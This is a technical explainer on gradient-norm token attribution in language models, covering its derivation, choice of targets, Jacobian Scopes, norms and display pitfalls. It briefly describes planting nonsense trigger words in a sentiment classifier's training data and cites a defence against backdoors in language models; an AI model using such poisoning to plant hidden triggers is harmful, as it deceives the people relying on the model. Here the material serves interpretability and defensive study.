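# Gradient-norm token attribution in language models and why it explains little about their internals

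## Tokens, embeddings, gradients and what counts as an explanation

Gradient-norm token attribution scores each word in a language model's input by how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in that word. It is one of a family of methods, called token attribution, that assign a number to every piece of the input, usually displayed as a coloured highlight over the text. Many papers call these scores saliency or salience. The gradient-norm version is among the oldest of these methods and among those that need the least computation, and it is still used. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applied variants of it to the open-weight models LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3. The scores are harder to interpret than to compute, because interpreting them depends on what a language model does between text and output, and on what a person wants an explanation to explain.

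### One prompt, from text to probabilities

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces part of what happens inside the model on this prompt, so it is a convenient example.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt has ten tokens if each word and the colon count as one. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a row of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers in a large table. Training sets these numbers and they stay fixed afterwards, so both occurrences of "the" in the prompt get the same row.

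From this point on, the model computes only with vectors. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that add to a running vector at each token position (the "residual stream"). This vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it twice.

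The first addition comes from the attention block, which consists of several attention heads. A head computes a set of weights over the current position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of the transformed vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the running vector. The feed-forward block follows. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector $x$ at a given position:

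$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x \text{ and the vectors before it})$$
$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Only attention moves information between positions. Whatever "Dallas" contributes to the prediction after "is" must therefore pass through attention heads somewhere along the way.

To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

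A model's internals are the layers, attention heads and intermediate vectors between its embeddings and its output. Anyone with the model's weights can print every number in them, but the numbers are hard to interpret because there are so many and they have no labels.

### Gradients and back-propagation

A derivative measures how fast one number changes as another changes. Suppose $h = 2a + b$ and $z = h^2$, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1, so that $h$ is 3 and $z$ is 9. Raising $a$ by 0.01 raises $z$ to 9.1204, an increase about twelve times as large as the change in $a$. The derivative of $z$ with respect to $a$ is 12. A gradient is the list of derivatives of one output with respect to each of its inputs, which here is (12, 6).

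Back-propagation finds the gradient without nudging the inputs. It works backwards from the output, multiplying rates of change. Near $h = 3$, $z$ changes 6 times as fast as $h$, and $h$ changes twice as fast as $a$ and as fast as $b$, so $z$ changes 12 times as fast as $a$ and 6 times as fast as $b$. Both calculations use the factor of 6, which needs computing only once. In a large network this sharing saves a lot of computation, because a single backward pass gives the derivative of one output number with respect to every number that fed into it.

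Developers use the backward pass in training to work out how to adjust the model's weights. Attribution extends the pass to the embeddings, without changing the weights. A person picks a target, such as the logit of "Austin", and runs the prompt forward once and backward once. This produces a gradient vector for each of the ten tokens, with as many components as the token's embedding. The token's score is the norm of that vector. The two occurrences of "the" have identical embeddings but will generally get different scores, because they are at different positions and the later computation treats them differently.

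The obvious alternative to using gradients is to delete each token in turn and see how the output changes. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) point out in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that this takes one extra run per token. On a prompt of several thousand tokens, that requires far more computation than the gradient method.

The gradient stops at the embedding because tokens are discrete, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*. The numbers in a token's embedding can vary smoothly, but there is no "Dallas" plus 0.01, so a derivative with respect to the token itself does not exist.

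The technique came from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, computed the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel, and displayed the magnitudes as an image called a saliency map. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the derivatives are that function's weights. They credited a 2010 paper on Bayesian classification with a similar idea. Within months, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) applied the method to film reviews in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, and used the highest-scoring sentences as automatic summaries. Later work more often cites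 *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) took derivatives with respect to word embeddings in sentiment classifiers. Because each word is represented by a long vector, applying the method to text requires choosing how to combine many derivatives into one score. Simonyan and colleagues had only three derivatives per colour pixel, and used the largest of the three magnitudes.

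### Three questions about an output

A person who sees the model answer "Austin" might want to know which prompt tokens the answer depends on, which internal parts produce it, or what steps the model takes from the prompt to the answer. People tend to phrase all three questions as "why did it say that?", but the methods for answering them differ. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, uses token attribution for the question about inputs and circuit analysis for the question about components. A circuit is a group of heads and feed-forward units that jointly carry out a task. Ferrando and colleagues make a similar distinction between attributing an output to inputs and attributing it to model components.

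The Dallas prompt shows how much the questions differ. The answer surely depends on "Dallas" and "capital", but that dependence is consistent with at least two computations. The model may have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin, or it may first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital.

Lindsey and colleagues had to examine the model's internals to find out. They built a replacement model that approximates the original with more interpretable units, called features, and found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote "Austin". They found features for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Then they gave the original model the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They concluded that the model does use the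 two-step route, alongside a direct shortcut. Scoring the ten tokens could not have shown this, if only because "Texas" is not one of them.

Work of this kind is slow and often fails. The same researchers report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that the replacement model captures the original only imperfectly. Liu and colleagues note that methods for tracing internals require substantially more computation than gradients and are more tied to a particular architecture. They include activation patching among these methods, in which a researcher overwrites an intermediate vector with one from another run to test whether it causes the output. These are decent practical reasons to ask only about the inputs.

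An explanation that answers only the question about inputs is shallow. "Shallow" refers to the explanation's scope and leaves open whether it is true, just as a detailed account of internal steps may be entirely false. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) mentions classifiers of film reviews for which "7 out of 10" is enough to trigger a positive verdict, even after someone rewrites the rest of the review to be negative. "The verdict depends on the rating" is a shallow but correct explanation of such a classifier, and a developer who learns it can remove the ratings from the training data without knowing anything about attention heads.

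The main risk with shallow explanations is that people read too much into them. A heat map over a sentence suggests that the model adds up the words, each with its own weight. Feng and colleagues object that this is untrue unless the model does take a weighted sum. Most models do not. The heat map shows which words matter, but readers also infer from it how the model combines them, which nobody measured.

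### Faithfulness and plausibility

A shallow explanation can also mark the wrong tokens. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Earlier work had often mixed the two.

No token score can meet that definition of faithfulness if it is taken strictly, because a row of numbers over the input does not describe a process. Under a narrower reading, which is more useful here, token scores are faithful to the extent that the high-scoring tokens match what the output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg leave room for this reading. They treat a heat map as a set of testable claims about which parts of the input matter more, and they want faithfulness judged by degree because any explanation simpler than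 the model will be inaccurate somewhere.

Filippova and Ebert describe an experiment that shows the difference between the two standards clearly. They added two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to the vocabulary of a sentiment classifier and planted them in part of its training data. When a text contained both words, its label depended only on which came first, negative for "zeroa" and positive for "onea". The trained model correctly classified every test text containing the pair, while a similar model without this training did no better than chance, so there is little doubt that the trained model relied on the two words and their order.

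If the model is given "a charming and onea fun zeroa movie", the rule makes the label positive. Almost any reader would accept a highlight on "charming" and "fun", but it would be wrong, because swapping "onea" and "zeroa" makes the label negative even though both adjectives are still there. The faithful highlight is on those two meaningless strings, which makes it look like a bug.

Asking people whether a highlight looks sensible therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, even though every highlight is arbitrary.

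Agreement with experts doesn't show that an attribution is correct, either. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical cancer detector trained on X-rays from two sources, a general hospital and a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. The detector could reach the same diagnoses as a doctor by relying on the timestamp. A map that highlighted the tumour would then match the doctor's judgement but misdescribe how the detector works.

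Attribution methods also disagree, sometimes completely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" has the highest gradient norm but the lowest score under gradient × input, a signed measure computed from the same gradient. The disagreement may arise partly because the two methods measure different things. But a developer who wants to know whether the classifier habitually reacts to famous names can't tell from these two sets of scores.

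Running the model again on altered text does help. Li and colleagues tested the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In one of their models, a simple recurrent network, the scores were high for the second clause and low for "I hate the movie", yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When they gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently returned a positive label. The first clause had therefore made the label negative despite its low scores. Li and colleagues suspected that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for a network this nonlinear.

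## How the gradient norm is computed and what it measures

The gradient norm measures the target's strongest response to a very small change in one token's embedding. This meaning is exact, even though first derivatives can be a rough guide to a nonlinear network.

### The procedure

Let $F$ be the target, such as the logit of "Austin" for the Dallas prompt, and let $X$ be the table of the prompt's embeddings, with one row $x_t$ for each position $t$. Back-propagating from $F$ to $X$ yields a second table of the same shape, whose row $t$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_t$. The score of the token at position $t$ is the length of that row:

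$$s_t = \left\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}\right\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,k}}\right)^2}$$

Here $k$ runs over the numbers in the embedding. In pseudocode, with a simple rescaling for display at the end:

```
X = embed(tokens)            # one row per position
F = target(model(X))         # a single number
G = gradient(F, X)           # same shape as X
for t in positions:
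    s[t] = sqrt(sum(G[t]**2))
show(tokens, s / max(s))
```

The program has to treat the rows of $X$ as separate variables, even when two of them hold the same token. Training instead adds up the gradients from every position where a token occurs, because it updates that token's single row in the vocabulary table. Scores taken from that sum would be the same for two occurrences of "the".

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, give working code for the method. A small function captures the embeddings as they enter the first layer, and the code then calls the software's gradient routine. Their target is the model's loss on chosen output tokens, which is the negative log-probability. The minus sign reverses every gradient vector but doesn't change its length, so the scores are the same as for the log-probability. *Unmasking Backdoors*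 (2025), a defence against hidden triggers planted in language models, uses the same formula with the logit of the predicted class as its target.

### A worst case without a sign

Write $g_t$ for the gradient at position $t$, and suppose the embedding $x_t$ moves by a small vector $\delta$ while everything else stays put. To first order, the target changes by the dot product $g_t \cdot \delta$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large a dot product can be:

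$$g_t \cdot \delta \;\le\; \|g_t\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$$

To first order, a move of length $\varepsilon$ can change the target by at most $\varepsilon s_t$. The move $\delta = \varepsilon g_t / \|g_t\|_2$, which points along the gradient, reaches this limit. Liu and colleagues use this argument to justify their scores.

Most moves of length $\varepsilon$ produce a much smaller change than the worst case. An embedding in LLaMA-3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, and a move in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The average squared change over all directions is $\varepsilon^2 s_t^2 / 2048$, so the typical change is about one forty-fifth of the worst case. That factor is the same for every token, so the score ranks tokens by typical change as well as by worst-case change. Neither interpretation applies to replacing one token with another, which moves the embedding a long way in one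 particular direction.

Reversing the best move lowers the target by $\varepsilon s_t$, so the score measures both the largest possible increase and the largest possible decrease. It does not show whether a token supports "Austin" or counts against it. Partly for this reason, Yin and Neubig (2022) left the gradient norm out of the user study in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, in which people had to guess which of two words GPT-2 would produce.

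The sign can't be recovered from the gradient alone, because the gradient is a vector with 2,048 components. A signed score also requires specifying a change to the token's embedding. Gradient × input, for example, takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) recommends that product when it matters whether a token counts for or against a decision, and uses the L2 norm (the ordinary length above) to measure the absolute size of a token's contribution.

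### An example with two tokens

Take a model with two input tokens whose embeddings have two numbers each, $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$, and let the target be

$$F = 3u_1 + 4u_2 + 2v_2$$

Its value is $3 + 0 + 4 = 7$. The gradient for token one is $(3, 4)$, so its score is the length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. The gradient for token two is $(0, 2)$, so its score is 2.

Moving $u$ by 0.1 along its gradient takes it to $(1.06, 0.08)$ and raises $F$ to 7.5, an increase of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The opposite move lowers $F$ to 6.5. A move of the same length at right angles to the gradient, to $(1.08, -0.06)$, leaves $F$ at 7. For token two, a move of length 0.1 can raise $F$ to at most 7.2. If the last term were $-2v_2$, token two would lower the target, but its score would still be 2.

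Gradient norms do not divide the target's value among the tokens. The scores here add up to 7, the value of $F$, only by coincidence. Adding 10 to $F$ raises its value to 17 and changes neither score.

This $F$ is linear, so its gradients are the same whatever the tokens are, whereas a real model's gradients depend on the tokens. Suppose the middle term is $4u_2v_2$ instead of $4u_2$. $F$ is still 7, because $u_2$ is 0, but the gradient for token one is now $(3, 4v_2) = (3, 8)$ and its score rises to about 8.5. Token one's score now depends partly on token two, which a heat map doesn't show.

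### Choosing the target

Attribution methods explain a number, but a language model outputs text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls any function that turns text into a number a "scalarizer". Some of its scalarizers measure the similarity between two texts, which suits methods that only rerun the model. Computing a gradient norm requires a number that varies smoothly with the logits, and different choices of number can produce quite different attribution maps for the same prompt.

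The simplest choice is the logit of one token, which does not have to be the token the model ranked first. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the word that actually comes next in a story, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Tenney and colleagues let users enter a different output, and point out that this changes the question from why the model made its prediction to what would make it predict something else.

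A prompt token can score high on this target even if it affects "Austin" and "Houston" equally and so does nothing to favour one over the other. The log-probability allows for this. Writing $z_a$ for the logit of token $a$ and $p_b$ for the probability of token $b$, its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_a = \nabla z_a - \sum_b p_b \nabla z_b$$

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Subtracting it leaves the effect on "Austin" relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

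Using the probability instead of its logarithm multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, $p_a$, so the ranking doesn't change. Similarly, in a two-class classifier that turns a single logit into a probability, the logit and the probability give the same ranking. This is consistent with Bastings and colleagues' finding that gradient norms identified the planted tokens in their text classifiers equally well from logits and from probabilities. The result doesn't carry over to a language model, where a token's probability also depends on tens of thousands of other logits.

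Log-probability scores also shrink as the model becomes more certain. The formula above can be rearranged as

$$\nabla \log p_a = (1 - p_a)\left(\nabla z_a - \text{average of the other logits' gradients}\right)$$

where the average is again weighted by probability. If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.999, every score carries a factor of 0.001. The order of the tokens within the prompt survives, but anyone who compares raw scores between prompts may largely be comparing how confident the model was.

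### Why this word and not that one

The difference between two logits is a more specific target. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the normalizing term cancels. Yin and Neubig give GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking". An ordinary map tends to highlight the last token, "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. In their illustration, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking".

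A contrastive gradient norm must subtract the gradients of the two logits before taking the norm. Suppose these gradients with respect to some token are $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$. Both have length 5, so subtracting the lengths gives 0, even though the token can strongly affect which of the two outputs the model prefers. The difference between the gradients is $(0, 8)$, which has length 8. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) introduces contrastive scores in general as one score minus another, but for gradient norms it correctly subtracts inside the norm.

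A sensible alternative token can be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a logit-difference target to mistakes that models made on standard benchmarks, using a different attribution method. They required that substituting the alternative token put the model back on a correct path. They also required a logit gap above 1 (odds of about 2.7 to 1), partly because numerical rounding alone can shift the gap by about 0.5. Only 17% of the failures on an agent benchmark and 41% of those on a mathematics benchmark met the conditions.

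Sometimes each alternative answer corresponds to several tokens. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that label cases HIGH or LOW. It sums the probabilities of all the tokens for each label and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums, so the result does not depend on one spelling. It scores tokens with a signed method related to gradient × input, but the gradient norm of the same target would also work.

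### Explaining a whole answer

For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual target is the log-probability of the entire text:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) and *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both use this sum with other attribution methods. The answer's text stays fixed, and the model scores each token given the actual tokens before it, a procedure known as teacher forcing.

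Longer answers need no extra backward passes, since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Methods that use higher derivatives don't always have this advantage. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, reports a cost that grows roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens.

The single map is convenient but hard to interpret. Each output token contributes a gradient with its own factor of $1 - p$, so tokens with a probability near 1 add little to the map. If the model gave "Austin" a probability near 1 but split its probability between starting with "The capital" and starting with "It", the map could mostly reflect the choice of opening. Gradients from different output tokens can also point in opposite directions and cancel.

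Fixing the text also excludes part of a prompt token's influence. The token may have led the model to write a certain word early in the answer, and that word may have determined a later one. The target includes the token's effect on the early word, but not the effect that the choice of that word had on the later one, because the early word can no longer change.

One remedy is to explain only part of the output at a time. The tool by Tenney and colleagues lets a user select output words and sets the rest of the sum to zero. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a software library for attribution, produces a grid with a separate set of scores for each output token, which requires one attribution step per token. It also counts the earlier part of the answer among the inputs, which makes sense because once the model has written "The capital is", those words influence the next token just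 as the prompt does.

### The three Jacobian Scopes

Sometimes no single token is the right target. A phrase can have several good translations, for example, and choosing one to explain would be arbitrary. Liu and colleagues put the logit and two broader targets into one framework. Let $y$ be the final vector at the last position, after the model's last rescaling step, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns $y$ into logits. Token $a$ then has logit $z_a = w_a^\top y$, where $w_a$ is that token's row of $W$. Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every number in $y$ with respect to every number in $x_t$. Computing all of $J_t$ would take one backward pass per number in $y$, or 2,048 passes for LLaMA-3.2 1B.

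Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing a direction $v$ and defining the influence of token $t$ as $\|v^\top J_t\|_2$. This is the gradient norm of the target $v^\top y$ with $v$ held constant, so computing it takes only one backward pass. The three variants each use a different $v$.

| Variant | Direction $v$ | Score | What the score concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | $w_a$ | $\lVert w_a^\top J_t\rVert_2$ | the logit of token $a$ |
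| Fisher Scope | $q_1$, defined below | $\lVert q_1^\top J_t\rVert_2$ | the probabilities of all possible next tokens |
| Temperature Scope | $\hat{y} = y/\lVert y\rVert_2$ | $\lVert \hat{y}^\top J_t\rVert_2$ | the model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is another name for the gradient norm of a logit. The contrastive target also fits the framework, with $v = w_a - w_b$.

Fisher Scope starts from a difficulty. The standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. At the unchanged prompt it is therefore at its minimum, where its gradient is zero for every token. A plain gradient norm of this quantity would leave the whole map blank. The first useful information is in the second-order term. For a small move $\delta$ in the embedding of token $t$, the divergence is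 approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J_t^\top M J_t\, \delta, \qquad M = W^\top\!\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W$$

where $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. $M$ is called the Fisher information matrix, and the model's ordinary output is enough to compute it. Its eigenvectors $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are directions for $y$, ordered by how strongly a step along each changes the probabilities, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the strengths. Averaged over all directions of $\delta$, the divergence is proportional to $\sum_i \lambda_i \|q_i^\top J_t\|_2^2$. Fisher Scope keeps the first term and drops the rest.

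That is a substantial cut, since in LLaMA-3.2 1B the first direction accounts for about 37% of the eigenvalue total on average, and the first ten for about 65%. Liu and colleagues defend the shortcut by reporting that adding more directions barely improved their benchmark scores.

If the vocabulary has only two words, $a$ and $b$, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the matrix $M$ reduces to $p(1-p)(w_a - w_b)(w_a - w_b)^\top$. Only the direction $w_a - w_b$ has any effect, so Fisher Scope ranks the tokens exactly as the difference between the two logits would. When a real model splits most of its probability between two words, Fisher Scope should give results close to those of the contrastive target, without anyone having to specify the words.

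Temperature Scope uses the length of $y$. Because $Wy = \|y\|_2\, W\hat{y}$, lengthening $y$ without changing its direction widens all the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The derivative of $\|y\|_2$ with respect to $y$ is $\hat{y}$, so the score is the norm of the gradient of this length.

Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for continuing a series of numbers. In this task, the model may spread its probability in a bell curve over about twenty candidate values, so the logit of a single value, such as "84", summarizes the prediction poorly. If the logits divided by $\beta$, where $\beta = \|y\|_2$, follow a parabola $-b(n-\mu)^2 + c$ around the most likely number $\mu$, the bell curve has variance $1/(2\beta b)$. For a fixed $b$, a larger $\beta$ therefore gives a narrower forecast.

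For ordinary text, Liu and colleagues relate the score to entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy always falls as $\beta$ rises if the direction of $y$ stays the same. But changing an embedding usually changes the direction of $y$ as well as its length, and the change in direction can also affect the entropy, which Temperature Scope doesn't account for. The library by Sarti and colleagues, which appeared three years earlier, offers entropy as a target, so Liu and colleagues overstate the novelty of their work when they write that earlier gradient methods explained only a single logit or log-likelihood.

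### What it costs

On one translation example, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass, on a single NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics card. In training, the backward pass usually takes longer than the forward pass because it has to compute gradients for all the model's weights. Attribution can skip the weight gradients and compute only those that lead back to the embeddings. A single timing is only indicative, but the method is clearly fast enough to use interactively.

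Memory can be a tighter limit than time, since the backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass and long prompts produce many of them. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so someone who can only send text to a commercial model and read the reply cannot compute a gradient norm. Almost no one outside Anthropic can compute it for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

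### From gradients to a highlighted text

One remaining choice is which norm to use to turn each token's gradient into a score. Ferrando and colleagues define the score with a general $L^p$ norm, which leaves $p$ open. Yin and Neubig use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, as does the work on brain data, while Tenney and colleagues use L2. Like the L2 norm, the L1 norm describes a worst case, but for moves in which each number in the embedding can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others.

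The L1 and L2 norms can rank tokens differently. A gradient of $(5, 0)$ is larger than $(3, 3)$ under L2 (5 versus about 4.2) but smaller under L1 (5 versus 6). Bastings and colleagues found that the choice of norm made no real difference in practice, but that averaging the components gave worse results. In BERT, a transformer often used for classification, both norms placed 87% to 100% of the planted tokens at the top of the ranking, depending on the dataset, compared with 34% to 46% for the average. Positive and negative components cancel in an average, so a token with a large gradient can get a score near zero.

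Many words consist of several tokens. Sarti and colleagues give the example of "Explanation", which a tokenizer may split into "Expl" and "anation". Tenney and colleagues add the scores of the pieces, whereas *PromptRobust* (2023) adds the gradient vectors and then takes the length of the result. If the pieces have gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$, the word scores 10 under the first method and 0 under the second.

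Adding the scores gives the worst case when each piece can move in whichever direction has the most effect, whereas adding the vectors gives the worst case when all the pieces must make the same move. It is hard to think of a reason to want the second. Adding scores favours long words, and favours whole sentences and paragraphs even more. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look more important than they are, but saw no serious problem in the cases they tried.

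Rescaling the scores for display can also mislead. *PromptRobust* maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. In the two-token example, this turns 5 and 2 into 1 and 0, so token two seems to have no influence. Dividing by the largest score gives 1 and 0.4, which preserves the ratio. Both methods discard the overall scale, so a prompt in which no token has much influence gets as vivid a map as one in which a single token has a large influence.

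Anyone computing these scores also has to decide how to treat special tokens, such as the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's in chat models and the start-of-text marker that most models receive. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how such uninformative tokens attract a great deal of attention. In LLaMA and similar models, the first token frequently receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Attention weights and gradients are different quantities, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the same phenomenon raised the scores of early tokens in one of their Temperature Scope maps. A start marker is identical in every prompt, so a high score on it does little to explain why two prompts get different answers. If it has the highest score, dividing by that score also makes every other token look pale.

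The clinical study leaves the chat markers in the input and omits them only from the displayed map, which is safer than deleting them from the prompt because deletion would change the computation under study. Admoni and colleagues exclude punctuation and formatting from the scores to reduce noise. This makes the maps easier to read, but it assumes that the model ignores whatever a person would ignore. A filter for meaningless tokens would have removed the planted words "zeroa" and "onea" from the sentiment classifier's scores.

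## Sensitivity, contribution and the gap between real tokens

A high gradient norm means that some small change to a token's embedding would change the target a lot. The token may still contribute little to the target's current value, and the output may stay the same whichever real word replaces it. Other scores measure these effects, and people easily confuse some of them with the gradient norm.

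### Sensitivity and contribution

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) distinguishes sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input changes the output, from the effect that each input word has on the prediction. The paper calls this effect saliency, but because others use that word for gradient norms too, "contribution" is clearer. The gradient norm measures sensitivity. Gradient × input measures contribution, by taking the dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding:

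$$g_t \cdot x_t = \sum_k g_{t,k}\,x_{t,k}$$

In the two-token model $F = 3u_1 + 4u_2 + 2v_2$, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$, the gradients are $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 2)$, with norms 5 and 2. Gradient × input gives 3 and 4, which reverses the ranking. Token one's gradient is long mainly because $u_2$ has a coefficient of 4, but $u_2$ is 0 here, so it adds nothing to $F$. Both rankings are correct, since a small change to token one could change $F$ more than an equally small change to token two, while token two contributes more to the current total of 7.

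A dot product is also the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$g_t \cdot x_t = \|g_t\|_2\,\|x_t\|_2\,\cos\theta_t$$

Gradient × input is 5 × 1 × 0.6 = 3 for token one and 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for token two. The gradient norm doesn't depend on the embedding's length or the angle between the gradient and the embedding. A token with a very long gradient gets a gradient × input of zero if the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding.

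Gradient × input also makes it easier to answer contrastive questions, such as why a model predicted "Austin" rather than "Houston". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the contrastive score as the dot product of a token's embedding with the gradient of the logit difference. Because dot products are linear, subtracting the token's "Houston" score from its "Austin" score gives the same result, which is not true of gradient norms.

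According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), gradient × input is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. In the toy model the estimate is exact, because replacing $u$ with $(0, 0)$ lowers $F$ from 7 to 4. Gradient × input is thus a cheap approximation to one form of ablation, whose score is

$$F(X) - F(X \text{ with token } t \text{ blanked})$$

Ablation runs the model on the altered input, so it measures the effect of that alteration exactly. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a blank token. Deleting a token shifts all the later ones, only some models have a mask token, and a vector of zeros is generally not the embedding of any word.

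Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that gradient × input implies a comparison with zero, whether or not zero is a sensible reference. Zero is sensible for their images of handwritten digits because it is the background colour. For text, where zero lies relative to the embeddings is largely an accident of training. Suppose someone added $(1, 1)$ to every embedding in the toy model and had the model subtract it again as its first step. The output and gradients would be the same for every text. But the embeddings would be $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and gradient × input would be 10 and 6 instead of 3 and 4, so token one would again rank first.

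One remedy is to measure from a real token. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a modified form of back-propagation for language models, subtracts the embedding of a space from each token's embedding before taking the dot product. The score then estimates the effect of replacing the token with a space. Adding the same vector to every embedding doesn't change the score, because the subtraction cancels that vector.

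### Scores built from lengths

Some scores use the embedding but discard the sign. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, multiply the gradient and the embedding number by number and take the length of the resulting vector:

$$\|g_t \odot x_t\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k (g_{t,k}\,x_{t,k})^2}$$

They present this as a variation of gradient × input. Both methods give scores of 3 and 4 in the toy model, but only because each embedding has a single non-zero number. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the embedding is $(4, -3)$, the two products are 12 and −12. Gradient × input adds them to get 0, while the variation takes the length of the vector $(12, -12)$, which is about 17.

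The length of the elementwise product is another measure of sensitivity. Raising each number $x_{t,k}$ by a small fraction $r_k$ changes the target by $\sum_k g_{t,k}x_{t,k}r_k$, so the score measures the target's largest response to small percentage changes. It also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating $u$ and its gradient together by 45 degrees changes neither the gradient norm nor gradient × input, but raises this score from 3 to about 3.5. This dependence matters for Modarressi and colleagues, who judge their attention-based attribution method by how well it agrees with the score.

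A comment on an online forum recommended the square of the same length, under the name "normgrad", for highlighting important tokens. Squaring leaves the ranking alone but exaggerates the differences on a heat map, turning 3 and 4 into 9 and 16. The name comes from Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, a study of image classifiers, but their main score has a different formula:

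$$\|g_t\|_2\,\|x_t\|_2$$

Rebuffi and colleagues derive this score by imagining an extra layer that multiplies the vector at every location by the identity matrix, which changes nothing. They then ask how much each location would contribute to changing that matrix in a training step. A location's contribution is a table of the products of each gradient number with each input number, and the square root of the sum of their squares is $\|g_t\|_2\|x_t\|_2$. This gives the toy model's tokens scores of 5 and 4, so the two formulas called "normgrad" rank different tokens first. The forum formula is closer to a variant called selective NormGrad, which drops the negative products before squaring and summing the rest and taking the square root.

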